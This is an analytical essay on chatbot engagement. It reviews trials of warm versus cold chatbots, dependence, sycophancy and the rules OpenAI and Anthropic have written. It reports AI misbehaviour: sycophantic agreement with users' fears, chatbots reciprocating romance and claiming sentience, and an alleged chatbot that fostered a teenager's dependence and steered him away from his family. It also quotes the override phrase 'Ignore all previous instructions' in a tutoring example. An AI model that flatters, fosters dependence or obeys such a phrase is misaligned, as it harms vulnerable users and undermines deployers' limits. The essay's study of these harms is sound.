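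Chu and colleagues see this as a failure. They argue that questions help people work through distress rather than dwell on it, and that developers should make sustained follow-up an explicit goal. The more common complaint is that chatbots keep asking questions. Chu and colleagues may be right, but they didn't measure whether users felt better. A chatbot that remembers last week's conversation needs fewer questions to understand this week's, and a referral is sometimes the best reply. Asking users to say more can also prolong brooding if they have already told the story several times.

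### Which behaviours help a patient recover

A hypothetical patient had a panic attack in a supermarket and now has her food delivered. She wants to be able to shop again.

**A reminder to practise** is easy to justify, because the panic app's users often skipped the exercises that frightened them. Gan and colleagues cite a review in which reminders, coaching and personal feedback gave modest to moderate increases in engagement. But the reminder should be about the exercise, such as "Today's task is ten minutes in the supermarket." If it only invites a user to chat, she can spend every evening discussing the supermarket and never go. Her daily use then looks excellent, even though the chatting has become another form of avoidance.

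**Warmth** makes it easier for her to admit that she is frightened, and it probably helps her form an alliance with the chatbot. It becomes harmful when the chatbot agrees with the fear. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), a commentary co-written by the psychiatrist Allen Frances, warns that companions made to "agree and affirm" can reinforce psychotic beliefs, suicidal feelings and eating disorders. This is a clinical opinion rather than a trial result, but designers can use it to distinguish accepting her feeling ("That sounds terrifying") from accepting her belief that the shop is dangerous ("You're right to stay away"). Accepting the belief makes the next visit harder.

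**Reassurance on demand** carries the clearest risk for anxious patients. A patient whose heart is racing might ask a chatbot whether she is having a heart attack. When it tells her she isn't, she feels better, so next time she asks sooner. CBT therapists try to break this cycle because each answer brings relief without teaching her to tolerate the doubt. A chatbot can keep answering kindly long after her husband would have tired of the question.

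The chatbot still needs to answer questions about new or unusual chest pain fully, including when to call an ambulance. Once a doctor has ruled out heart trouble and the patient knows the pattern, the chatbot could ask what she feared last time and what actually happened. None of the trials above compared this approach with simple reassurance, so the case for it is based on how therapists treat anxiety rather than on evidence about chatbots.

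Therabot's creators think its **constant availability** may be one reason it worked. Availability matters a great deal to someone who can't get a therapist, and National Elf Service cites the head of a British mental health trust who said that waits for psychological therapy exceed a year. But for our patient, using the chatbot could become what therapists call a *safety behaviour*, something she does to prevent a disaster that wouldn't have happened anyway. If she can shop only while typing to it, she may credit the chatbot with keeping her safe. Shopping this way could be a useful first step, but she should later leave her phone in the car.

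The same applies to social anxiety. The *Psychiatric Times* commentary recommends companion chatbots as a safe place to practise conversation. This practice is good treatment if the user then talks to a colleague at lunch, but it is avoidance if he eats at his desk with the chatbot instead.

**A plan for ending** sets a limit on the other behaviours. The chatbot and the patient could agree at the start that treatment will end once she has done the weekly shop alone for a month. As she improves, daily reminders would become weekly and then stop, and she could return if the panic came back. They could also agree to review her progress after eight weeks, so that if she is no better, the chatbot helps her find a clinician instead of suggesting another eight weeks.

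Many people also bring their distress to companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants, which have no treatment goal and so no obvious point at which users should stop. A product sold as therapy can set a treatment goal, although some American states restrict AI therapy. Its maker could ask former users about their symptoms three months after they stop using it and judge the chatbot by their answers, including those from people who left after a week because they felt well.

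## Two month-long trials that varied both the chatbot's manner and the topic

Comparing a therapy app, a companion chatbot and an algebra tutor can't show whether a warm manner affects people differently in different contexts, because the products also have different users and owners. A better test randomly assigns each person a warmer or less warm version of the same model and, independently, a topic to discuss. Two research teams have run month-long trials of roughly this kind.

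Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the larger trial with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and report it in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the other trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI, gave people different versions of ChatGPT. They report it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

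| | UK trial | MIT and OpenAI trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,028 British adults in a month-long group, 1,506 in a single-session group | 981 American adults |
| Model | Llama 3.1 70B, made by Meta | ChatGPT running GPT-4o |
| Manner | Five intensities from cold to warm | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice |
| Topic | Emotional or political | Personal, non-personal or free choice |
| Memory of earlier chats | On or off | Not varied |
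| Use | 5–10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days |

Both teams assigned topics rather than products, so their trials test the context of use. They cannot show whether people respond differently to a product when its maker sells it as a friend or as an office tool.

### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues adjusted the chatbot's warmth with a *steering vector*, which changes the model's internal calculations directly. They used this instead of a system prompt telling the chatbot to be warm. A participant can undo that instruction by asking the chatbot to stop, and there is no clear way to write a prompt for exactly half as much warmth.

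A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length. The researchers add it to the model's own numbers at one layer, multiplied by a chosen amount:

new numbers = old numbers + λ × steering vector

If the model's numbers begin 2.0 and 5.0, and the vector begins 0.4 and −0.2, then setting λ = 0.5 changes the model's numbers to 2.2 and 4.9. Setting λ = −0.5 changes them to 1.8 and 5.1, which pushes the model the opposite way. At λ = 0, the model behaves as usual.

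To find a vector that controls warmth, the researchers had AI models write thousands of pairs of replies to the same messages. One reply in each pair showed relationship-seeking behaviour, including claims of lived experience, and the other avoided it. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Below, "warm" means the two positive settings and "cold" means the two negative ones.

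In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. When simulated users asked the chatbot mid-conversation to act like a close friend or more like a tool, steered models barely changed, while prompted models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale.

But the vector also changed how sycophantic the model was. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used less extreme settings, but its warm chatbots were probably still more sycophantic than its cold ones. Some of the effects below may therefore come from sycophancy rather than warmth.

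### Topics, memory and a single session

The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss emotional topics such as health, careers and relationships, and the other half to debate British policy. Each person chose from a list of 25 topics. In the political conversations, the chatbot always argued in favour of the policy, so the two groups differed in the chatbot's task as well as the topic. A debating opponent may be less comforting than a confidant, even if both are equally warm.

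For half of the participants, the chatbot also received summaries of their earlier conversations and instructions to use them. These participants rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among those whose chatbot had none. Memory had no significant effect on how much people liked the chatbot or how they felt after a month, though it did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. People also rated warm chatbots without memory as 13 points more personalised than cold ones, so a friendly manner can give the impression that a chatbot remembers.

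The single-session group talked to the chatbot once and answered another survey about a month later. Comparing this group with the repeated-use group helps show which effects need repeated use, but people weren't randomly assigned to one group or the other, so differences between the groups are weaker evidence than differences within either one.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone may check her phone fifty times a day and enjoy almost none of it.

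The researchers measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how boring or engaging the chatbot was and how much they liked it. They measured wanting by asking once a week how sad participants were that the week's conversations had finished. They call this sadness *separation distress*. It is close to one part of emotional dependence, though feeling a little sad at the end of the week is much milder than the term suggests.

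After one conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people found the warm chatbots a little less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. A company that chose between the two after a single conversation would have overestimated the warm chatbots' lasting advantage almost threefold, and training on thumbs-up clicks has the same weakness.

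Wanting showed the opposite pattern. Separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm chatbots. It rose over the month at every level of warmth, by about 2 points a week, and faster with warmer chatbots. People with warm chatbots also scored 10 points higher on feeling understood. They relied on the chatbot slightly more and were slightly more comfortable telling it personal things.

The weekly rise in distress came mostly from the last week, when the conversations were ending for good and the same question meant something different. The rise may therefore reflect growing attachment less than it appears to, but this can't explain why distress was higher with warm chatbots throughout.

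The table gives other results for the whole month. The numbers are points on 100-point scales, except in the last row.

| Outcome | Warm rather than cold | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable the chatbot was | +7.4 | +2.1 |
| How engaging it was | +5.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
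| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | −0.06 standard deviations |

Warmth made the chatbot more pleasant but no more useful. Topic affected people's intentions to seek AI companionship later at least as much as manner did, so adjusting tone alone may not be enough to prevent attachment. In the single-session group, neither manner nor topic had a significant effect on these intentions a month later.

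At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or say goodbye to the chatbot first. Pay was fixed, so participants weren't paid for the extra time a goodbye took. Even so, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as in the single-session group. People were most likely to say goodbye to moderately warm chatbots, but many also said goodbye to the coldest one, and there was no significant difference between warm and cold overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% liked it less afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings, which suggests that a chatbot can be too curt at a goodbye as well as too clingy.

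### The strongest effects came at moderate warmth

Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked around λ = 0.5 and fell at λ = 1, so more warmth didn't always make the chatbot more appealing. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. A chatbot may put people off if it goes beyond saying it is pleased to hear from them and claims to have had a childhood.

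Many users will dislike the most effusive companion chatbots, which offers some protection against them. But a company can't assume a product is harmless just because its manner is restrained. A designer who tones down an effusive chatbot until users stop complaining might end up with the version they become most attached to.

Ordinary chatbots have been moving towards that setting. The researchers gave 100 test messages to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by large and small developers, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model scored about the same as the trial's chatbot at λ = 0.27, slightly more than halfway from its normal behaviour to the peak.

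The comparison is approximate because GPT-4.1's scores may not match what a person would notice, and two models with the same score can be warm in different ways. The survey also predates every model released in 2026. Still, the comparison shows that relationship-seeking behaviour also occurs outside companion apps, and that the trial tested a range of warmth people already encounter.

### Better moods, but no better after a month

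People who discussed emotional topics also rated their mood before and after each conversation. A warm chatbot improved it by about 2.5 points more than a cold one, but the benefit shrank over the month. The researchers didn't measure mood in the political conversations, so it's unknown whether a warm chatbot has the same effect there.

After a month, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with other people). The estimates rule out all but very small average effects. For emotional health, the plausible range is from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better.

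People assigned to talk about their feelings and problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to talk about policy. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, too small for anyone to notice in their own life. The topics were assigned at random, so the difference is probably not due to unhappy people choosing to talk about their problems.

The difference between the two groups could mean that the emotional conversations did harm or that the political ones did good. The single-session group suggests that the political ones did good, because people in the political group had better emotional health than the single-session group, while people in the emotional group had about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe emotional conversations as a possible "opportunity cost". This interpretation is reasonable, but it relies on the comparison that wasn't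 randomised, and it is surprising that discussing policy with a chatbot would improve people's emotional health.

These results don't contradict the Therabot trial, which tested a purpose-built therapy chatbot on people with clinical symptoms. The British volunteers came from the general population and used an ordinary model, much as someone might use a general-purpose assistant for comfort.

### One more person in 23

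Averages can hide a minority who respond badly, so the researchers also worked out whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. This gave four groups:

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

They treated the last pattern, in which people enjoyed the chatbot less but missed it more, as a signal of dependency. They then calculated the *number needed to harm*, an epidemiological measure of how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected. It is one divided by the added risk. If a problem affects 20% of unexposed people and 25% of exposed people, the added risk is 0.05 and the number needed to harm is 20.

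| Comparison | Number needed to harm | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warm rather than cold manner | 23 | 4.3 percentage points |
| Emotional rather than political topics | 23 | 4.3 percentage points |
| Warm manner and emotional topics, rather than neither | 11 | 9.1 percentage points |

"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern because the classification uses only the direction of each trend. A person whose enjoyment fell slightly while her Friday sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone who couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot. The published figures also imply that the pattern occurred in about 18% of people who discussed politics with a cold chatbot, compared with about 27% of those who discussed emotional topics with a warm one. Two thirds of the cases in the second group would therefore probably have occurred even with a cold chatbot and political topics.

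In a talk on the institute's research, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) describes the findings as "addiction-like patterns". The paper is more cautious about that label because larger doses usually deepen an addiction, whereas the warmest chatbot put people off. Severe addiction also involves carrying on despite harm, which the trial didn't find in the general population. The paper suggests that "displacement" may be a better description, meaning displacement of any healthier activity, not just of time with other people.

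### Does the topic change the effect of warmth?

The separate risks of warmth and emotional topics add up to almost 9 percentage points, close to the 9.1 for both together. The drop from 23 to 11 therefore doesn't show that warmth is especially risky in emotional conversations.

This also does not prove that the two risks are independent. In a trial with equal-sized groups, the separate effects add up to the combined effect whatever the underlying pattern, because each separate effect is an average that includes the people who got both. The table illustrates this with two invented patterns, showing the share of each group in which liking fell and wanting rose.

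| Group | Warmth and topic act separately | Only the combination does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, political | 18% | 18% |
| Warm, political | 22.5% | 18% |
| Cold, emotional | 22.5% | 18% |
| Warm, emotional | 27% | 27% |

In both columns, the warm groups average 4.5 percentage points higher than the cold groups, the emotional groups average 4.5 points higher than the political groups, and the last group is 9 points above the first. A researcher who saw only those three differences couldn't tell which column they came from. That matters for policy because the first column would justify concern about warmth in every conversation, while the second would justify it only in emotional ones.

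The overall share was 23.0%. The first column averages 22.5% and the second about 20%, so the real figures seem closer to the first. But with roughly 400 people in each of the four groups, any extra effect from the combination of warmth and topic would have to reach about eight percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. The trial could have missed an extra effect as large as the separate effects of warmth and topic.

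A more direct test is whether the effect of warmth on an outcome differs between topics, which statisticians call an *interaction*. Kirk and colleagues tested for this in their main analyses. They report that the effect of warmth on how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot did not depend on the topic, and that people enjoyed some friendliness whether they were discussing a divorce or the railways.

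People did, however, find the cold chatbots more helpful for politics than for emotional topics, and the gap narrowed as the chatbot became warmer. Taken at face value, the gap was an estimated 8 points or so with the coldest chatbot and about 1 point with the warmest. This is the trial's best evidence that the right manner depends on context, but it is based on how helpful people felt the chatbot was, and neither manner had left them better off after a month.

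### ChatGPT in three voices

In the trial at MIT and OpenAI, participants used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with an engaging voice. The neutral voice had instructions to be more professional, and the engaging one to be more responsive and expressive. Each day, a third of the participants got a personal question, such as what they were most grateful for. Another third got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. The three modes and three topic conditions made nine groups of about 110 people each.

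In March 2025, the researchers reported several results that would trouble anyone who thinks expressive companions are risky and plain assistants are safe:

- People who used the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text, and slightly less lonely.
- People with personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent.
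- Among heavier users, impersonal topics went with more dependence than free choice did.

These differences were all tiny. The largest, between the engaging voice and text, was at most about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Most of that difference also appeared with the neutral voice, so it probably had more to do with speaking than with an engaging manner.

The later version of the same study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports "No significant effects" of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The March results still circulate, but they are no longer good evidence that engaging voices protect people or that impersonal topics endanger them.

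The March analysis could have produced such results by accident because it compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, even though the voice affected how long they spent. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16. The engaging voice might keep a mildly interested person talking for eight minutes, while only someone already attached would type for that long. Among people who spent eight minutes, the text users would then look more dependent, even if text had not increased their dependence.

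The result for impersonal topics has the same problem. People spent less time on these than on topics of their choice, so anyone who talked about the history of technology for twenty minutes a day was probably unusual to begin with. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but it doesn't ensure that people with equal use are comparable across groups.

### More time with the chatbot

The revision still showed that participants who spent longer with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use, and that they socialised less, whatever voice and topic they had. But participants chose how long to spend, so the trial gives no more evidence of cause here than an ordinary survey would.

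In *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a critique of the March version, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues argue that distressed people probably used the chatbot more. They imagine a man who starts the study extremely lonely and improves a great deal, but still finishes lonelier than most participants. If he also used the chatbot heavily, they say, the analysis would link his use to his loneliness and miss his improvement.

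The example is less damaging than it looks, because Fang and colleagues took each person's starting score into account. They were in effect comparing Jonny with other people who had started out very lonely. The revised paper also found that people who were lonelier or socialised less at the start didn't spend more time with the chatbot, according to a passage quoted in Forbes' *Emerging Research Reveals Psychosocial Twists About AI Chatbots And Human Minds*. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for starting scores wouldn't account for that.

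Ophir and colleagues make a stronger point when they note how small the associations are and how little people used the chatbot. Participants were asked to use it for five minutes a day and averaged 5.32. The heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes, barely above the minimum that Manoli and colleagues required of the Replika and ChatGPT users in their survey. The British participants spent less than an hour a week. We can't learn much from either trial about people who talk to a companion for three hours every night.

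The MIT and OpenAI trial also had no group without a chatbot, so although participants overall became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less, both changes could reflect the season. Ophir and colleagues treat the fall in loneliness as the study's main message, which is generous given how strict they are about the evidence of harm. They do accept that a lack of clear evidence of harm isn't evidence of safety.

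### Comparing the two trials

In both trials, the chatbot's manner made no detectable difference to loneliness over a month of light use. The results on attachment seem to conflict, since warmth increased attachment in Britain but the engaging voice didn't increase dependence in the United States.

The American trial, with more than 300 people using each kind of chatbot, was probably large enough to detect an effect the size of the British trial's. The British trial's 6-point effect on separation distress would equal about a quarter of a point on the American trial's five-point scale of dependence.

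However, the chatbots probably differed less from one another in the American trial. It compared an expressive voice with a professional one and with ordinary ChatGPT, which was already friendly, whereas steering in the other trial produced some chatbots that actively avoided any bond. Forbes quotes the revised paper as finding the most emotional content in the text conversations, so text was not a cold alternative to voice.

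The trials' questions also differed. Many people will admit to being a bit sad that a month of conversations is over, but far fewer will say they need a chatbot. Average dependence in the American trial started at 1.45 on a scale whose lowest score is 1. The researchers took this first measurement after a week of use, so adjusting for it would have hidden any attachment that formed in the first few days. In the British trial, people had settled by the end of the first week on whether the chatbot was more like a friend or a tool.

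*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) suggests that the user's view of the chatbot also matters. The companion's effect on people's relationships with others depended on how human-like they thought it was, and those who most wanted social contact tended to see it as more human-like. The researchers couldn't assign people these views, so this is only a plausible explanation. It fits the British results, in which warmth made people see the chatbot as more of a friend and AI as more conscious.

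The British trial is the more useful of the two for assessing the claim that context should govern behaviour. People found the coldest manner less helpful in emotional conversations, which gives designers of chatbots for that purpose a reason to avoid it. The case for warmth is much weaker for a chatbot that discusses policy, because people enjoyed the warmth and became more attached but didn't find the conversation any more useful.

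## General-purpose assistants: one chatbot used in every context

Companies sell tutoring, companion and therapy chatbots for a stated purpose, which gives developers a starting point for deciding how the chatbot should behave. *General-purpose assistants* such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini lack that starting point because their makers offer them for almost any task. The same person may ask one for help with algebra, a cover letter and a breakup in a single day.

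The UK AI Security Institute surveyed British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support. It reports that 68% used general-purpose assistants for this and 5% companion products. Both percentages must refer to that third, since only a third of adults had done this at all. That means about 23% of all adults had used a general-purpose assistant this way, and fewer than 2% had used a companion product.

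These are shares of people, not hours, so someone who spends every evening with a companion chatbot counts the same as someone who once told ChatGPT about a bad day. The results also depend heavily on how a survey is worded. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 13% of American teenagers reported using generative AI for emotional support, while 52% reported regularly using AI for companionship.

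Emotional conversations are still a small part of an assistant's use. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthropic that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", which covers emotional support, personal advice and companionship. This is compatible with the British survey. A woman who uses an assistant for 100 ordinary tasks and talks to it three times about her divorce has used AI for emotional support, though 97% of her conversations were about something else. A developer that designs for the typical conversation will overlook the three about her divorce.

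### From homework to confiding

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, after the 16-year-old died by suicide. According to their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about his anxiety and then about suicide. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him to depend on it and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death.

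If the family's account is right, nothing about the product marked the change from homework help to conversations about hopelessness. Follow-up questions and memory of earlier chats suit a student revising for an exam. When the same student starts to describe hopelessness, those features can make the chatbot the main place he talks about it. A rule OpenAI had set for a homework helper would have covered the first weeks but given no useful guidance for the later ones.

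One lawsuit can't tell us how often this happens, though the study of "relational drift" mentioned earlier found milder cases.

### What long conversations contain

Moore and colleagues studied some of the worst cases, using the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many of these people came from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and all 19 showed signs of delusional thinking. Around half included discussions of AI sentience, and around half included pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default for much of the period they covered.

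The researchers had a Gemini model apply 28 labels, such as "expresses romantic interest" or "claims to be sentient", to every message, then looked at which labels went with longer conversations. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer.

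Moore and colleagues found that romantic messages and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations, but their method can't establish that declarations of love keep people talking. They compared messages at the same relative point in a conversation, such as halfway through, where a longer remainder simply means a longer conversation. People who already plan to talk for a long time may be more willing to say "I love you", and the researchers write that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

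The order of messages within a conversation is a little more informative. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Users often expressed romantic interest first, and the chatbot reciprocated. A human acquaintance who didn't feel the same way would usually say so, which gives the other person a reason to stop.

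Everyone in the study had reported harm, so it offers no comparison with people who had long conversations and weren't harmed. Most of the chats were with models that OpenAI has since replaced, and benchmarks are a better guide to current ones. Still, the logs show that a general-purpose assistant can behave like the most intense kind of companion chatbot even when it isn't marketed as one.

### An update that reached every kind of user

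A developer's mistake in a general-purpose assistant also affects every context at once. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, the same update went to people who wanted a bug fixed and people who wanted advice about a marriage. OpenAI had added a reward signal from thumbs-up clicks, changed how the model used memory, and trained it on fresher data. It wrote afterwards that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

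None of the automated evaluations that the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to trial users' approval.

Three days after the release, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let some volunteers try models early, and to hold back a model because of its behaviour even when its metrics were good.

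Average scores can hide this kind of fault even when a company measures the right thing. Suppose an update improves ordinary conversations by 2 points on some scale of benefit and worsens emotional conversations by 20. If 3% of conversations are emotional, the average still rises by 1.34 points. User ratings are a worse measure than a scale of benefit, since someone in distress may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with everything she fears. To see the damage, a developer would have to identify the emotional conversations and score them separately.

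### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI's Model Spec has a counterpart at Anthropic, which calls its own document a constitution.

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave each rule a level that determines who can change it. Four of the rules directly concern engagement.

| Rule in the 2025 Spec | Level | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| No relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human contact | Root | Nobody |
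| No flattery at the expense of honest feedback | User | Deployers and users, by saying so explicitly |
| Questions that serve the user's goals, and a goodbye in return for a goodbye | User | Deployers and users, by saying so explicitly |
| The tone of a colleague, not a close friend | Guideline | Deployers and users, even just through their own tone |

A deployer that built a companion app on OpenAI's model could therefore ask for a flattering friend, but not for one that turns users against their families. OpenAI's usage policies and its general commitment against manipulation set further limits. This arrangement is a serious attempt to let context decide some behaviours while fixing others for everyone. Its weak point is the wording of the root rule, because a single reply such as "Leaving already?" hardly undermines anyone's desire for human contact, but a year of such replies might.

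The 2025 Spec also shows how hard it is to write rules about conversation. If a user signs off with "Talk to you later!", the model should say goodbye too, and OpenAI lists "Is there anything else I can help you with?" as a mistaken reply. But the model shouldn't wrap up a conversation before the user does, so after a plain thank-you, OpenAI recommends asking whether the user needs anything else.

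According to OpenAI, the model should ask questions to fit its replies to the user's interests and goals, "not merely to keep the conversation going". Yet one approved reply, to a user who finds the planets' orbits incredible, ends by asking whether this makes him wonder about other aspects of astronomy. It is hard to say which of his goals that question serves. OpenAI was stricter about spoken conversations, where a clear question should usually get a direct answer and no follow-up question. It rejected one spoken reply partly for ending with a question much like the astronomy one, "What do you like best about chimpanzees?"

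OpenAI dropped most of this style guidance from the Model Spec of 29 October 2026, and style should now depend more on what users prefer, according to the German trade site KIberblick (*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). OpenAI organises the new Spec around five values, and two of its additions matter most for engagement.

One rule concerns context, including memories of earlier conversations. The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", as quoted by KIberblick. If a user once mentioned his sister's exam and now wants a spreadsheet, asking about the exam would break this rule, though the question might be welcome when he next talks about his family. The model also shouldn't turn a one-off request into a standing preference. If someone asks for a tender, playful tone on a lonely evening, the model shouldn't use it in her work emails the next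 morning. A preference the model has only inferred can never override the same person's explicit instruction.

The other addition concerns human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". This gives a model reason to avoid fostering dependence, but it also limits what the model can do to prevent it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". The model can point out something the user may have overlooked, such as that he might regret sending an angry email, but should then leave the decision to him. If a student were still chatting at two in the morning before an exam, the model could mention the hour but could not refuse to continue.

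Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, considers the new Spec similar to the old one overall. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That is a drawback for engagement behaviour, where most cases are hard. An auditor could check whether a model followed the old rule about goodbyes by reading a few hundred farewells, but two reasonable people could read the same farewells and disagree about whether the model had supported the user's agency. OpenAI also says, as it did in 2025, that its current models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

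Anthropic states in its constitution, published in January 2026, that Claude should not "actively optimize for engagement or reliance". Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is. We return to such friends because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, Claude can simply write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming, but doing so would hinder someone who has said they want to improve.

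This standard explains why the student and the programmer in the earlier cases should get different answers to the same request. But to apply it, the model must judge what each person would endorse on reflection, usually from a few lines of text.

### Setting behaviour by product

A developer has four main ways to decide how an assistant behaves. It can set the behavior for each product, have the model adjust it to each conversation, let users choose it in their settings, or use one restrained default everywhere.

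Choosing by product works best when the deployer knows something that won't come up in the conversation. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a deployer tells the model to act as a maths tutor and give hints instead of solutions. A student then writes "Ignore all previous instructions" and demands the full solution. OpenAI wants the model to keep giving hints. Nothing in the student's message would justify that, but the deployer knows the student is 14 or 15 and in an algebra class.

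Moore and colleagues also base their rule on the type of product, recommending that general-purpose chatbots never claim to be sentient or express romantic or platonic interest in users. This rule is simple to test, and people who want a simulated romance can still use an app that offers one. The ban on platonic interest may go too far, since it could rule out harmless remarks such as "I enjoyed working on this with you."

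The main objection is that a general-purpose assistant is one product with hundreds of purposes. Makers can offer separate versions, and OpenAI has begun to do so by age. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reports that the version for 13- to 17-year-olds is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. He asks why OpenAI doesn't give adults the same protection if it knows how to. One answer is that adults have a stronger right to choose a chatbot that pretends to be fond of them. That is a reason to give adults the option, but it doesn't settle which version should be the default.

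A separate version can also fail at its purpose. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. The group had tested the chatbot extensively and found failures in five areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). A parent who trusts the product's label may watch less closely, even if the chatbot doesn't behave as the label implies.

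### Reading the conversation

A model that reads the conversation can adapt to what a person is doing at that moment. The woman with 100 tasks and a divorce gets brisk help with the tasks and patient responses about the divorce, without changing apps or settings. Of the four approaches, only this one could detect a homework conversation turning into something else.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress more reliably and guide people towards support in the real world. More than 170 mental health experts helped. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. This figure is based on OpenAI's own standard for a good response and doesn't measure whether users were better off.

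Because emotional conversations are rare, false alarms are common. If Anthropic's estimate is rounded up to 3%, 300 of every 10,000 conversations are emotional. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 270 emotional conversations and 485 that are not. The 90% and 5% are invented for illustration.

| | Emotional | Not emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 485 |
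| Not flagged | 30 | 9,215 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 |

Of the 755 conversations the detector flags, only 270 (36%) are emotional. The detector catches 90% of emotional conversations and wrongly flags only 5% of the others, but most of its flags are still wrong because emotional conversations are so rare.

Detecting emotional dependence would be harder still, since most people who discuss their feelings aren't dependent. If 10 of the 10,000 conversations involved dependence, the same detector would find nine of them and raise about 500 false alarms. On a companion app where half of the 10,000 conversations were emotional, it would find 4,500 of the 5,000 emotional conversations and raise 250 false alarms, so about 95% of its flags would be correct. Knowing the product therefore makes conversations easier to interpret, though the product alone doesn't determine how the chatbot should behave.

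Moore and colleagues give some idea of how a real detector performs. Their labelling model flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and two researchers confirmed 69 of them (85%). For violent thoughts, the researchers confirmed 82 of 133 (62%). The team had chosen strict cut-offs to avoid false alarms, and the logs came from people in serious trouble, so the same model would probably be wrong more often in ordinary conversations. It also had trouble telling role-play from sincere statements, and people use many euphemisms for suicide.

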